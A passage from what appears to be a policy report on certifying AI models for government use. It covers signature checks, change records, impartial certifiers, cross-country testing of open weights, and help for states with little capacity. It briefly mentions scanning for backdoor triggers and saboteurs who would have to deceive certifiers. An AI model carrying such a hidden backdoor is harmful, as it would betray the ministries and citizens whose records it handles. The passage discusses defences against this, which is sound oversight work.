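A narrow certificate would still be useful for a model that handles medical records or government files. The certifier could confirm that the developer signed the model, kept records of who changed it and disclosed its base model, and that a scanner found no backdoor trigger. A saboteur would then have to deceive several people and leave false records behind. The certificate should apply only to the exact file tested, because fine-tuning or compressing the model creates a new file.

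Buyers could read too much into a certificate. The US standards agency approved the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, so a certificate that a product followed the standard would in effect have certified the generator's weakness. A ministry that trusted a certificate might also give an AI agent more access than it should.

Finding an impartial certifier is difficult. A commercial laboratory depends on fees from the developers it examines. The US institute that evaluates Chinese models belongs to a department that promotes American exports, and a Chinese state laboratory would face similar suspicions of bias in the United States. Huawei paid for its British evaluation centre and the British government supervised it. The resulting reports were frank, but other governments had to trust Britain's judgement.

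Open weights allow a better arrangement, in which laboratories in two or three countries that distrust each other test the same file with published methods. Nobody would then have to believe that any single laboratory was neutral. This would work less well for training records, which developers would not want to show to a rival state, and for hosted models, which a company can change after the test.

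Governments already accept each other's security certificates for some products under an agreement based on Common Criteria, an international standard. About 30 countries take part, but China and Russia do not. The UN experts left open who should certify products and whether one state should recognise another's certificates.

### States with little capacity

Few governments could run such a laboratory. In 2021 the United Nations experts observed that differences in states' capacity to secure their systems increase the risk "for all States". Drafts of the OEWG's 2025 report included a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms and called for training suited to each country, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*.

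Signature checks are the cheapest first step because the software is free and needs no AI specialists. A small national team could check each approved model once and keep a copy for every ministry to use, which would also protect the ministries if someone later tampered with the hub. Neighbouring countries could share one testing laboratory or accept results from several foreign ones. A state with no laboratory can still restrict what its AI agents may do.

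Smaller states may also benefit from rules they did not write. A company that redesigns its product for the European market will often sell the same version in Kenya or Peru, although it has no duty under EU law to report incidents there. But these states had little say in the rules. No African or Latin American agency co-authored CISA's July 2026 guidance.

A government can also copy the G7 template into its own purchasing rules. It should not reject every list with gaps, because a local start-up that fine-tunes Qwen cannot know what data Alibaba used. The G7 agencies let suppliers mark several entries as unknown. Under the same rule, the start-up could still bid, and the ministry could see which parts of the product nobody has checked.
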